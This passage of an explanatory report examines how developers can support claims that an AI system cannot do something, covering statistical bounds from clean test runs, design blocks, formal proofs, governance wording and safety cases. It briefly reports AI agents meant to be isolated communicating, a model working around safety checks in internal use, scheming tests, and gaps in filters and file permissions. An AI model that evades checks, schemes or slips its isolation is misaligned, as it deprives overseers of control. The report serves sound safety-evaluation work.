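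Safety engineers treat software differently because its failures come from design faults rather than from parts wearing out at a measurable rate. Aviation authorities accept evidence that the developer followed a demanding process of reviews, tests and documentation, which is stricter for more critical software. The software standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

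Littlewood and Strigini object to this arrangement, which they summarise as demanding a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove the software achieves it, and then certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. Defenders reply that if nobody can demonstrate such a low probability, it is right to certify software without that proof. Other engineers reject probabilities for design faults altogether and want better practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini answer that engineers can determine which practices give better assurance only by using probabilities.

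A developer's record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will not be reliable enough. That calculation assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure that similarity.

### "Practically eliminated"

Under the design requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), nuclear plants must "practically eliminate" sequences of events that could release large amounts of radioactive material, or release it too early for people to take shelter or leave. A sequence counts as practically eliminated if the conditions for it are physically impossible, or if experts can regard them, with a high level of confidence, as extremely unlikely to arise.

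A designer who claims physical impossibility has to identify a feature of the plant that rules the event out. For example, hydrogen cannot burn in a reactor building full of nitrogen, as long as the nitrogen keeps oxygen out. Under the other meaning of practical elimination, the event must be extremely unlikely and the evidence must justify high confidence that it is. The IAEA's definition gives no number for the probability or the confidence. The association of western European nuclear regulators, WENRA, adds that a plant's owner cannot claim practical elimination just because a calculated probability falls below a general cut-off. Designers must still add any reasonable measure that would reduce the risk further.

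| Wording | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely improbable" (aircraft) | About one in a billion flight hours or less, and no single failure is enough | Component failure rates, analysis of combinations, and a controlled development process for software |
| "Practically eliminated" (nuclear), by impossibility | The conditions cannot physically arise | The laws of physics and the features of the plant |
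| "Practically eliminated" (nuclear), by unlikelihood | Extremely unlikely, with high confidence | Engineering analysis and probability calculations together |

A trained reader can tell from the aviation phrase which rate the engineer is claiming. Engineers can use the nuclear phrase either because an event is impossible or because it is unlikely, so the reader has to check which applies in the safety case, the document that sets out the argument. Both phrases would mislead someone who read them in their everyday sense, but each has a published definition that an inspector can hold the engineer to.

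Definitions alone do not strengthen the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the proposed British version of the EPR reactor required a protection system that fails at most once in a billion demands. About 20 years earlier, the limit for the system at Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in England, had been once in 10 million. The requirement had become a hundred times stricter, but the methods for checking it had not improved to match.

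### Removing the means

AI developers can also make an action impossible by removing something that the system needs to perform it. At the lowest level, they can forbid individual tokens. Before each draw, the program sets a forbidden token's score to minus infinity, which softmax converts into a probability of exactly zero. In the three-token example at the start, forbidding b at temperature 1 leaves probabilities of 0.953 for a and 0.047 for c. Unlike top-p, this rule excludes b at every temperature.

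Like truncation, however, forbidding a token seldom blocks every route to an action. A list of permitted outputs is much safer than a list of forbidden ones. If the program lets a model write only "approve" or "refuse", no prompt can make it write a deletion command. But the model can still cause the loss of the ledger if another program responds to "approve" by emptying the folder that holds it.

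Permissions work on actions instead of words, but they also have gaps. On Linux, an agent could still delete `ledger.csv` after a user marks it read-only, because deleting a file normally depends on permission to change the folder, not the file. An agent that owns the file could also make it writable again. A tester who tried only to edit the ledger would see an error message and conclude that the protection worked.

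Relying on a missing connection has the same weakness. A computer with no link to any network cannot send an email, but the designer may have forgotten a link, such as a storage folder that two machines share. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated.

Exclusion by design therefore works only if the block functions as intended and covers every route to the action. A permitted list makes coverage easier to check, since the designer has to examine only what the system allows. It also prevents the system from doing some useful tasks, such as freeing up space when it has no way to delete files.

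### Testing the block directly

A block, such as a filter on the file agent's commands, is easier to test than a model because the tester doesn't have to wait for the agent to write a dangerous command. The tester can type dangerous commands into the filter directly, including ones the agent would write once in a billion runs, and see whether it stops them.

Engineers can combine the two tests, because the event rate is the rate of dangerous attempts multiplied by the share of attempts that get past the filter. Suppose the agent makes no attempt in 3,689 runs, and the filter stops all 3,689 attempts that the tester feeds it. The attempt rate and the share that gets past the filter are then each below 0.1% at 97.5% confidence. Their product is below 1 in a million at 95% confidence, after 7,378 tests instead of 3 million ordinary runs.

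The calculation is valid only if the attempts in the filter test resemble those the agent would make. A difficult input, such as a strange folder name, could confuse the agent into deleting the wrong file and also hide that file from the filter. If the tester used only ordinary names, the filter's failure rate on the agent's own attempts could be far above 0.1%.

### Proof for every input

For some programs, engineers can prove that a failure never happens on any permitted input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, which made them impractical for most software.

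Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A clean fuzz test is a null result, so an untested input may still cause a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected results of 239 such tests into mathematical statements, and Claude wrote proofs that they hold for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. A small checking program, the kernel of the proof system Rocq, verified the proofs.

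The resulting claim is an impossibility claim with clear limits. It names:

- the program: a particular compiled test program, running as a single thread
- the event: a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code)
- the inputs: anything under 64 megabytes
- the environment: a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory

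The proof covers every case within those limits without needing a confidence level or an assumption about which inputs are typical, but it supports no claim outside them. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may contain other bugs. An input of 65 megabytes might cause a crash, and so might a multithreaded version of the program.

A similar claim about the file agent could be that the filter never passes on a command that changes `ledger.csv`, whatever text the model writes, up to 100,000 characters per command. The proof would concern the filter, an ordinary program, and would treat the model's output as arbitrary input, so it would hold even if an attacker controlled every word the model wrote. Proving that the model itself never writes a dangerous command is much harder. Zhao and colleagues observed in 2019 that engineers could not prove a machine-learning design correct, despite intense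 research. For that reason, Zhao and colleagues would also apply the proof to a simpler system around the design.

### Where a correct proof can still mislead

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini identified two problems with proofs. A proof may contain an error, or it may be correct about a description that does not match the real system. They expected better techniques to reduce the first problem, and computer checking has largely done so, but the second remains. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. For example, if the filter's specification covers deleting and editing the ledger but not moving it to another folder, even a perfect proof does not show that the filter blocks the move.

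Faults can also lie in the software beneath the part that was proved correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts a fuzz test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used data-compression program. The test exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. The overflow was in the runtime of Lean, the supporting software on which the verified program ran. Gunton reviews the verification of a virtual machine's core components. The verification established strong security properties for certain parts, but it had known limitations, and further gaps came to light later.

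Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such data, an assessor can only guess how much confidence a new proof deserves.

Even a barrier that might not work can make a loss less likely than a low event rate does. Suppose the file agent tries to remove the ledger once in 2,000 runs, and a developer is 99.9% sure that a block stops every attempt. In the worst case, there is a 0.1% chance that the block stops none, so the average event rate is 1 in 2 million runs. An unblocked agent with that rate in independent runs would have a 39% chance of removing a ledger at least once in a million runs. With the block, the chance is at most 0.1%, because a ledger can be lost only if the block has a gap. But if the block stops nothing, about 500 ledgers would be lost in those million runs, so the developer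 still needs backups and a way to notice the first loss.

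## What do governance documents claim, and how should they be read?

AI laws and company safety policies rarely state that a model "cannot" do something. They refer instead to risks that a developer has "ruled out", "sufficiently minimized" or judged "acceptable". Aviation has a published number for "extremely improbable", but these phrases have none. A reader has to find out what evidence each phrase requires and what the developer must do if that evidence is missing.

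The main texts are the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and company policies, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Developers can follow the *Code of Practice* to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Wording | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| European code | Systemic risk "conclusively ruled out" | Whether a developer may use a less advanced method of assessment |
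| European code | Systemic risks are "acceptable" | Whether a developer may release the model |
| Anthropic | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | Whether a company meets Anthropic's recommendations for the industry |
| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Whether OpenAI may deploy a model with a "High" capability |

### The European code

The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter covers "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and people losing control of a model. Its strictest wording is in the introductory recitals, where developers who sign the code recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by simpler ones.

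The phrase therefore describes an exception. A developer with a weak model might use it to avoid an expensive evaluation, but no developer has to rule out a risk conclusively before release. The code gives no confidence level for "conclusively". No test could show that a probability is exactly zero, so the word is sensibly read as meaning that the simpler method leaves no serious doubt.

Under the code, a developer must determine that a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. For each of four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the developer must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer therefore makes at least one claim of inability about each risk.

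The developer must also leave a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, safeguards that fail, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. For example, a developer whose last evaluation missed a skill that users soon discovered should allow for another miss.

The code requires tests to have internal validity (accurate results within the test), external validity (results that indicate how the model behaves elsewhere) and reproducibility. It lists large enough samples and calculations of statistical power only as examples of how to show internal validity, so a developer can apparently comply without calculating the power of any test. It sets no minimum number of trials.

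The duties on elicitation are more specific. Testers must match the skill of likely misusers and the tools that the model will have in planned products. They must also match the tools in known products built on similar models if the developer "cannot exclude" that people will use the new model in the same way, so uncertainty about future use requires a stronger test.

Developers report all this to the EU's AI Office. They must justify their conclusion and describe the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can reveal a badly broken test, but they are a weak check on the judge. If the judge had wrongly cleared 1% of the outputs, five samples would have only a 4.9% chance of including at least one of those errors. That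 chance would reach 95% only if the judge had wrongly cleared about 45% of the outputs.

A developer can avoid some of the work by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a "negligible" margin of error. Small benchmarks cannot establish this, even when they show no significant difference between the models. If two models each answer about half of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 19,000 questions, or fewer if the models tend to miss the same ones.

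### Company policies

Anthropic's wording has changed considerably. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model with existing protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that required stronger ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

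In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that any company whose model reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" for safety. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, the company should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and says it cannot commit to all the recommendations unless competitors follow them too.

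Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, a claim that a model is "below the threshold" is the developer's own judgement.

Some thresholds include a cost limit. One test for automated AI research is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model that could do so at six times the cost would have the ability but would not meet the test. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between February and May 2026 and a fifth in July. The May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A statement that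 a model is below a threshold therefore needs to specify the version of the policy.

OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document in May on new legal requirements.

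Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, with its early warning tests, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

### American state law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, uses the term "catastrophic risk" rather than the EU's "systemic risk". Catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* groups both kinds of risk under one term.

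The California law requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to summarise the results, but it does not require them to rule such risks out. It also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An unqualified claim that "our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" could be hard to defend under that standard if the only evidence were 50 failed attempts with a simple prompt. The developer could safely publish the number of attempts and the conditions instead.

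Company wording can also end up in law. According to GovAI, frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### "Ruled out", "cannot rule out" and "no evidence"

Suppose a developer decides that a model has a dangerous capability if it succeeds at a certain task in at least 10% of attempts. The model fails all ten attempts. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%, so the developer cannot rule the capability out. The developer can also truthfully write that it found no evidence of the capability, which gives the impression that the model lacks it.

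| Wording | What it means | Result that would justify it here | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rules out" | The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that the capability is present | 29 failures in 29 attempts | Releasing a dangerous model |
| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence is too weak to reject that assumption | 10 failures in 10 attempts | Releasing a dangerous model, if safeguards follow |
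| "No evidence of" | Nothing observed suggests the capability | 10 failures in 10 attempts, or no attempts at all | Restricting a harmless model |
| "Does not have the capability" | The model lacks the ability | No count by itself | Depends on the argument behind it |

"Ruled out" puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must run a large enough test before the model can pass, whereas "no evidence of" puts it on people who suspect a danger, who often have less access to the model. A developer who treats "no evidence" as a pass also has an incentive to test less, because a smaller test is less likely to find anything. This is a practical concern, since Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several well-known negative results were underpowered.

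Even 29 failures rule out the capability only under the tested conditions. To claim that the model "does not have the capability", the developer also needs evidence that better elicitation would not have changed the result.

"Cannot rule out" is cautious but can be uninformative, because it is true both of any untested model and of a model that matches experts on most of the relevant tests, which is much more worrying. Readers need to know whether the doubt comes from weak testing or from the model's strong results.

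Developers sometimes rule out a difficult ability by testing an easier one. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research if it showed that the model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If automating research requires this ability, a model without it cannot automate research.

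A model that passes the checkpoint may still be far from automating research, but the developer can no longer use the checkpoint to rule out that capability. Failing the checkpoint doesn't rule it out either if a model can do the harder task without the easier one. That is a real possibility, since AISI found that new models do worse than their predecessors on a substantial minority of tasks.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

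In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had ruled out the need for these protections for every earlier model but could no longer clearly do so for Opus 4, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 needed the same level as Opus 4.

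OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and called the decision precautionary.

In both cases the developer could not rule out a danger and released the model with safeguards. Such an announcement does not mean that the developer has found the capability. The safety of the product then depends on whether the safeguards work, and more trials in which the model fails without them would not show whether they do.

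By mid-2026, several developers had reported that their tests no longer ruled out a high risk of misuse in biology or cyberattacks. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries made a broader claim in a statement of research priorities. They consider current tests generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst a model could do.

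This is right about claims that cover every possible prompt, tool and user, but too sweeping for claims limited to a named actor with stated resources. However, policies usually concern what determined people could do with a model, which is a much broader question.

### From a risk to a test result

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of cyberattacks to show how a developer could make one from an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. The paper defines inability as lacking the capability even with no safeguards in place. A control argument instead holds that the safeguards would stop the system, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the system would behave well even though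 it could do harm.

The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support them:

1. The developer starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into familiar kinds of attack and new kinds.
2. For familiar attacks, the developer describes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a person with no technical expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
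3. The developer chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as hacking exercises in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text.
4. The developer tests the model on these tasks, alone or with human help, and compares the results with those of apprentices.

Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest risk models, because a model that cannot help with a basic attack probably cannot help with a sophisticated one. Nobody can write tests in advance for new kinds of attack, so the developer needs evidence that it will monitor for them, revise the safety case when they appear and respond effectively.

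A statistical bound belongs in the fourth step. The template's example claim at this level is that the model "did not score higher than" the apprentices. This describes only the observed scores, and in a small test it can be true by luck. Suppose apprentices succeed in 20 of 100 attempts and the model succeeds in 5 of 50. The model's observed rate is half theirs, but its 95% interval runs from 3% to 22%, so its true rate could be as high as theirs. If the model instead fails all 50 attempts, its upper limit is 7.1%, which is below the apprentices' lower limit of 12.7%, so the developer can conclude that the model does worse on tasks of this kind.

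A bound of this sort on proxy tasks does not by itself establish a bound on real attacks or overall risk. Applying it to real attacks assumes that the tasks measure the right skill, and moving from risk models to overall risk assumes that the developer has not missed an easier attack. Goemans and colleagues propose recording such assumptions as separate claims that need their own evidence, and listing "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail.

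A rough calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of four things: the list of risk models, the choice of tasks, the elicitation and the statistical result. In the worst case the doubts add up, leaving 80% confidence in the whole argument. Unlimited trials would remove the doubt about the statistical result, but would raise this worst-case confidence only to 85%.

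This partly explains why Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for the overall risk. They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for advanced AI, so attaching test scores to one would suggest a precision the argument lacks. They concede that a qualitative threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The acceptable level of risk also depends on the system's benefits, which they leave for others to decide. None of these reasons is an objection to stating a numerical bound in the fourth step, where the developer has counts to base it on.

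### Safety cases since 2024

When Goemans and colleagues wrote, developers' safety arguments relied largely on models' inability to cause serious harm. Stronger models have made such arguments harder to support. Anthropic expects an early safety argument about the risk of an AI system sabotaging the company that uses it to rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities. As that risk becomes "harder to rule out", Anthropic expects to add restrictions on what models can access, monitoring, and evidence that models are not inclined to deceive. If AI systems come to produce much of the evidence, developers would also have to consider whether those systems have manipulated it.

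In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues its own goals. The company tested whether models could act undetected and understand their own situation well enough to scheme. It argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. "Almost certainly" is a judgement about the whole argument and does not come from counting failures.

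In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on an advanced model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

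In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection for research, staff use and public release. They include isolated computing environments, alignment tests, close monitoring and safeguards that block harmful output. These measures mostly support control arguments, so the relevant trials, as with the file agent's filter, are serious attempts to get past the barrier rather than routine tasks.

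Companies that build products on someone else's model need safety arguments too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. Barrett and colleagues started from Google DeepMind's scheming argument, but found that AI developers do not currently give customers safety cases for the models they sell. Customers therefore see test results without the argument that connects them to a particular use. Barrett and colleagues also warn that AI can now write safety cases that look coherent but that nobody in the company understands.

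### What published results allow

Reports on individual models often leave out the numbers needed to calculate a bound. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about advanced models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful cases and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. That result is presumably the 4 prompts in 328 reported in the Claude 2 model card, one of the nine disclosures. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

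The omission can make a developer's evidence look weaker as well as stronger. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean AdvBench run can justify a tenfold shift in the odds, which Kaur considers a stronger claim than any in current system cards.

The July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, which also limits what they can claim afterwards. It warns that poor elicitation can make a model look less able than it is, and that tuning prompts too closely to one test can make it look more able. It also asks evaluators to record every change they make to a prompt and its effect on the result. But it excludes the interpretation of results, red-teaming, tests of agents and tests of propensity. The last three produce many of the null results that matter most for safety.

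Readers therefore have to do the interpretation themselves. Three results from 2026 show how much depends on the unit and the elicitation.

| Result | One trial | Elicitation | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated deployment predicted no new kind of misaligned behaviour at or above about 0.003% | One reply | None beyond what ordinary users wrote | In similar conversations, any new kind that the judge can recognise is probably rarer than about 3 in 100,000 replies |
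| Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions in internal use | One completion, with many from the same session | None, since staff were doing their own work | The monitor caught this in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions |
| Epoch AI found that Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement on an existing training method | One whole research effort | 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong method to start from | Fable 5 did not solve this problem with these resources |

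OpenAI's figure is the closest to a zero-failure bound. By the rule of three, a bound of 0.003% requires about 100,000 independent replies with no failures, and a judge that would catch every failure. The figure concerns ordinary conversations, so it supports the claim that the model rarely misbehaves in that setting, but it does not show what the model would do if someone tried to provoke misbehaviour.

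Even one confirmed case caught by the monitor would show that the model can work around safety checks, so Anthropic's figure would not be a null result, however small the percentage. The low rate is still useful to a company estimating how many alerts its staff would have to review.

The Epoch test had the strongest elicitation of the three and the fewest trials. The model's experiments built on one another, so the whole effort counts as one trial, just as a red-teamer's campaign does. With no successes in one trial, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 95%. That bound ignores how far short the model fell, which Epoch also measured. A near miss and a complete failure both count as zero successes, but a complete failure is better evidence that the model would fail again.

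## How should a claim of inability be worded?

The claim "The file agent cannot delete the ledger" leaves out almost everything a reader needs to check it. A better claim has nine parts, which let readers recalculate the result, decide whether it applies to their own use, and know when to stop relying on it.

| Part | Example for the file agent | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and judge | Removal of a file that the user asked to keep, as flagged by a model that reads the log | Readers don't know whether overwriting counts |
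| System version and settings | Version 2.3, temperature 1, up to 30 commands per run | Readers apply the result to a different system |
| Elicitation and actor | Ordinary users, with no attempt to provoke a removal | Readers assume that the claim covers attackers |
| Trial unit | One task, run ten times | 300 trials look like 3,000 |
| Counts | No removals flagged in 3,000 runs on 300 tasks | Readers cannot calculate their own bound |
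| Bound and confidence | Below 1.5% of runs, at 95% confidence | "None" looks like a rate of zero |
| Deployment volume | One million runs a year | A low rate hides a large number of losses |
| Assumptions | Future requests resemble the test tasks | Readers don't know what would undermine the claim |
| Lapse | 1 June 2027, or any change to the model or tools | The claim outlives the system it describes |

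Published results often leave out even basic details of the test set-up. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of reported benchmark results, finds that 78% of results omit at least one, most often output length (77%) or decoding settings (76%), which include temperature. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises testers to record which company's servers ran the model, because providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

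### Four forms of claim

The table lists four ways to word a claim, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Count: "did not, in n trials" | "The agent did not remove the ledger in 300 runs." | A record of every run, including any that the tester discarded |
| Bound: "at most this rate, at this confidence, under these conditions" | "The agent removes the ledger in fewer than 1% of runs like these, at 95% confidence." | Independent trials, or an allowance for related ones, and a judge of known sensitivity |
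| Search: "not found by a search that finds this share of known cases" | "A search that found the fault in all 20 agents trained to have it did not find it in this agent." | Positive controls that resemble the real danger |
| Exclusion: "cannot, because the design excludes it" | "The agent cannot remove the ledger, because it has no write access to the server that holds it." | Proof or direct tests that the barrier works and covers every route |

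A count describes only what happened, so it stays true even if the agent removes the ledger on the next run. A bound extends the result to further runs under the same conditions. A search result covers inputs that ordinary users might never produce, and only it gives evidence about whether the model lacks an ability. Only an exclusion justifies an unqualified "cannot", and only for the installation that has the barrier.

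The order is not strict, because a bound usually concerns ordinary use and a failed search concerns attackers. A developer who wants to reassure people about both needs to report the bound and the failed search in separate sentences.

### Kaur's ladder and the STREAM standard

Kaur proposes a "claims ladder" that lists how many independent harm-free trials a developer needs before making each claim. In the table, a shift in the odds means a shift from the stated harm rate towards half that rate.

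| Claim | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has a 95% upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

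The claim in the first row can always be made, but it may not be very informative after a small test. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000, a run on AdvBench with no harmful outputs supports only that claim. Kaur wants the laboratory to publish the upper bound, 1 in 174, instead of reporting that it saw no harmful outputs.

Kaur provides a reporting template with 22 fields for developers to fill in for each model and each category of harm. One field records the highest claim on the ladder that the test supports. In another, which covers harms that may be too rare for any feasible test, the developer should declare that clean results cannot certify the model and name the other evidence it relies on. Kaur says that laboratories already hold all the data the template needs. That seems optimistic, because the fields on how often a search succeeds against dangerous and acceptable models require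 separate tests on control models.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum for partial credit and a higher bar for full credit. For example, a report should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and whether the developer chose those scores before the test. It should also state what evidence would have reversed the conclusion.

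| Part of the claim | Kaur's template | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Action and judge | Category of harm | Type of threat, grading method, and the grader's agreement with people or other graders |
| Version and settings | One form per model | Version, active safeguards, temperature and token limits |
| Elicitation and actor | Procedure, and its success rate on control models | Type of actor, prompts, tools and fine-tuning |
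| Trial unit and related trials | Unit, outputs per prompt and correlation | Number of test items and runs |
| Counts and bound | Exact counts, with bounds before and after allowing for related trials | Summary scores with a measure of uncertainty |
| Deployment volume | None | None |
| Lapse | None | A forecast of how much the model may improve with better elicitation |

Kaur's template and STREAM would work well together, since the template is stronger on statistics and STREAM is stronger on what the tester did. A developer would still have to add the deployment volume and the lapse date. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report can meet all its criteria even if the test was badly flawed.

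In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation and the evidence that would have falsified the conclusion.

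A claim of inability can mislead if it leaves out the test format. OpenAI tested o3 on a set of virology problems with one correct option each, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's designers later used their recommended version, in which a model has to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Saying that o3 was no better than its predecessor at virology problems would therefore have been fair for the easier version but wrong for the harder one.

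### From 3,000 clean runs to a sentence

Suppose the file agent's developer draws 300 tasks at random from recent customer requests and runs the agent ten times on each. The judge, a model that reads the logs, flags no removals in the 3,000 runs. In a separate check, it caught 90 of 100 planted removals. The developer expects customers to run the agent a million times in the next year.

| Assumptions | 95% upper bound | Removals in a million runs, at most |
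|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 runs independent, perfect judge | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| Each task counts as one trial, perfect judge | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| Each task counts as one trial, judge as measured | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between runs of a task, judge as measured | 0.21% | 2,100 |

Someone writing in haste would report the 0.10% bound in the first row. Counting each task as one trial is safer and raises the bound to 0.99%.

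The judge's errors raise the upper limit further. The judge caught 90 of 100 planted removals, so the lower 97.5% confidence limit on its sensitivity is 82.4%. With no flags in 300 tasks, the upper 97.5% limit on the flag rate is 1.22%. Dividing 1.22% by 0.824 gives 1.48%, which the developer should round up to 1.5%.

The last row uses the beta-binomial model described earlier. Its bound is seven times lower, but a test with no removals provides no evidence that the correlation is 0.1. The developer should therefore state 1.5% first, and mention 0.21% only if a similar test that did produce removals supports a correlation that low.

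At a rate of 1.5%, the chance of losing at least one file passes 10% after only seven runs, so the test comes nowhere near supporting a promise about a million. The developer could write:

> In November 2026, we ran version 2.3 of the file agent ten times on each of 300 randomly chosen customer tasks, at temperature 1 and with up to 30 commands per run. Our judge flagged no runs in which the agent removed a file that the user had asked to keep. After allowing for similarity between runs and for removals that the judge may have missed, we have 95% confidence that the agent removes such files in fewer than 1.5% of runs. At a rate of 1.5%, a million runs would include 15,000 removals, so customers should keep backups. The bound assumes that future requests resemble the test tasks and that the judge catches real removals as often as planted ones. It does not cover attempts to provoke a removal.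 It expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the model, its instructions or its tools change.

If there is only room for one line, the developer could write, "The system lost no protected files in 3,000 test runs, but the true rate of loss could be as high as 1.5%."

The same number of runs would have supported a stronger claim if they had covered 3,000 different tasks, once each. With the same judge, the bound would have been 0.15%, which would still allow 1,500 removals in a million runs. If the developer wants to promise that customers will lose no protected files, blocking the agent's access to those files is more realistic than the tens of millions of clean runs that the promise would otherwise need.

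### Three vague sentences, rewritten

The three vague sentences below are invented, but they follow common patterns. A law might say, "A developer shall not release a model that is capable of carrying out a serious cyberattack." Taken literally, no developer could prove compliance, because someone might always find a set-up in which the model succeeds. A testable version would be:

> A developer shall not release a model unless tests show, with 95% confidence, that it completes the reference attack in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each attempt shall allow at least $1,000 of computing and the best publicly available tools. A result is valid for six months.

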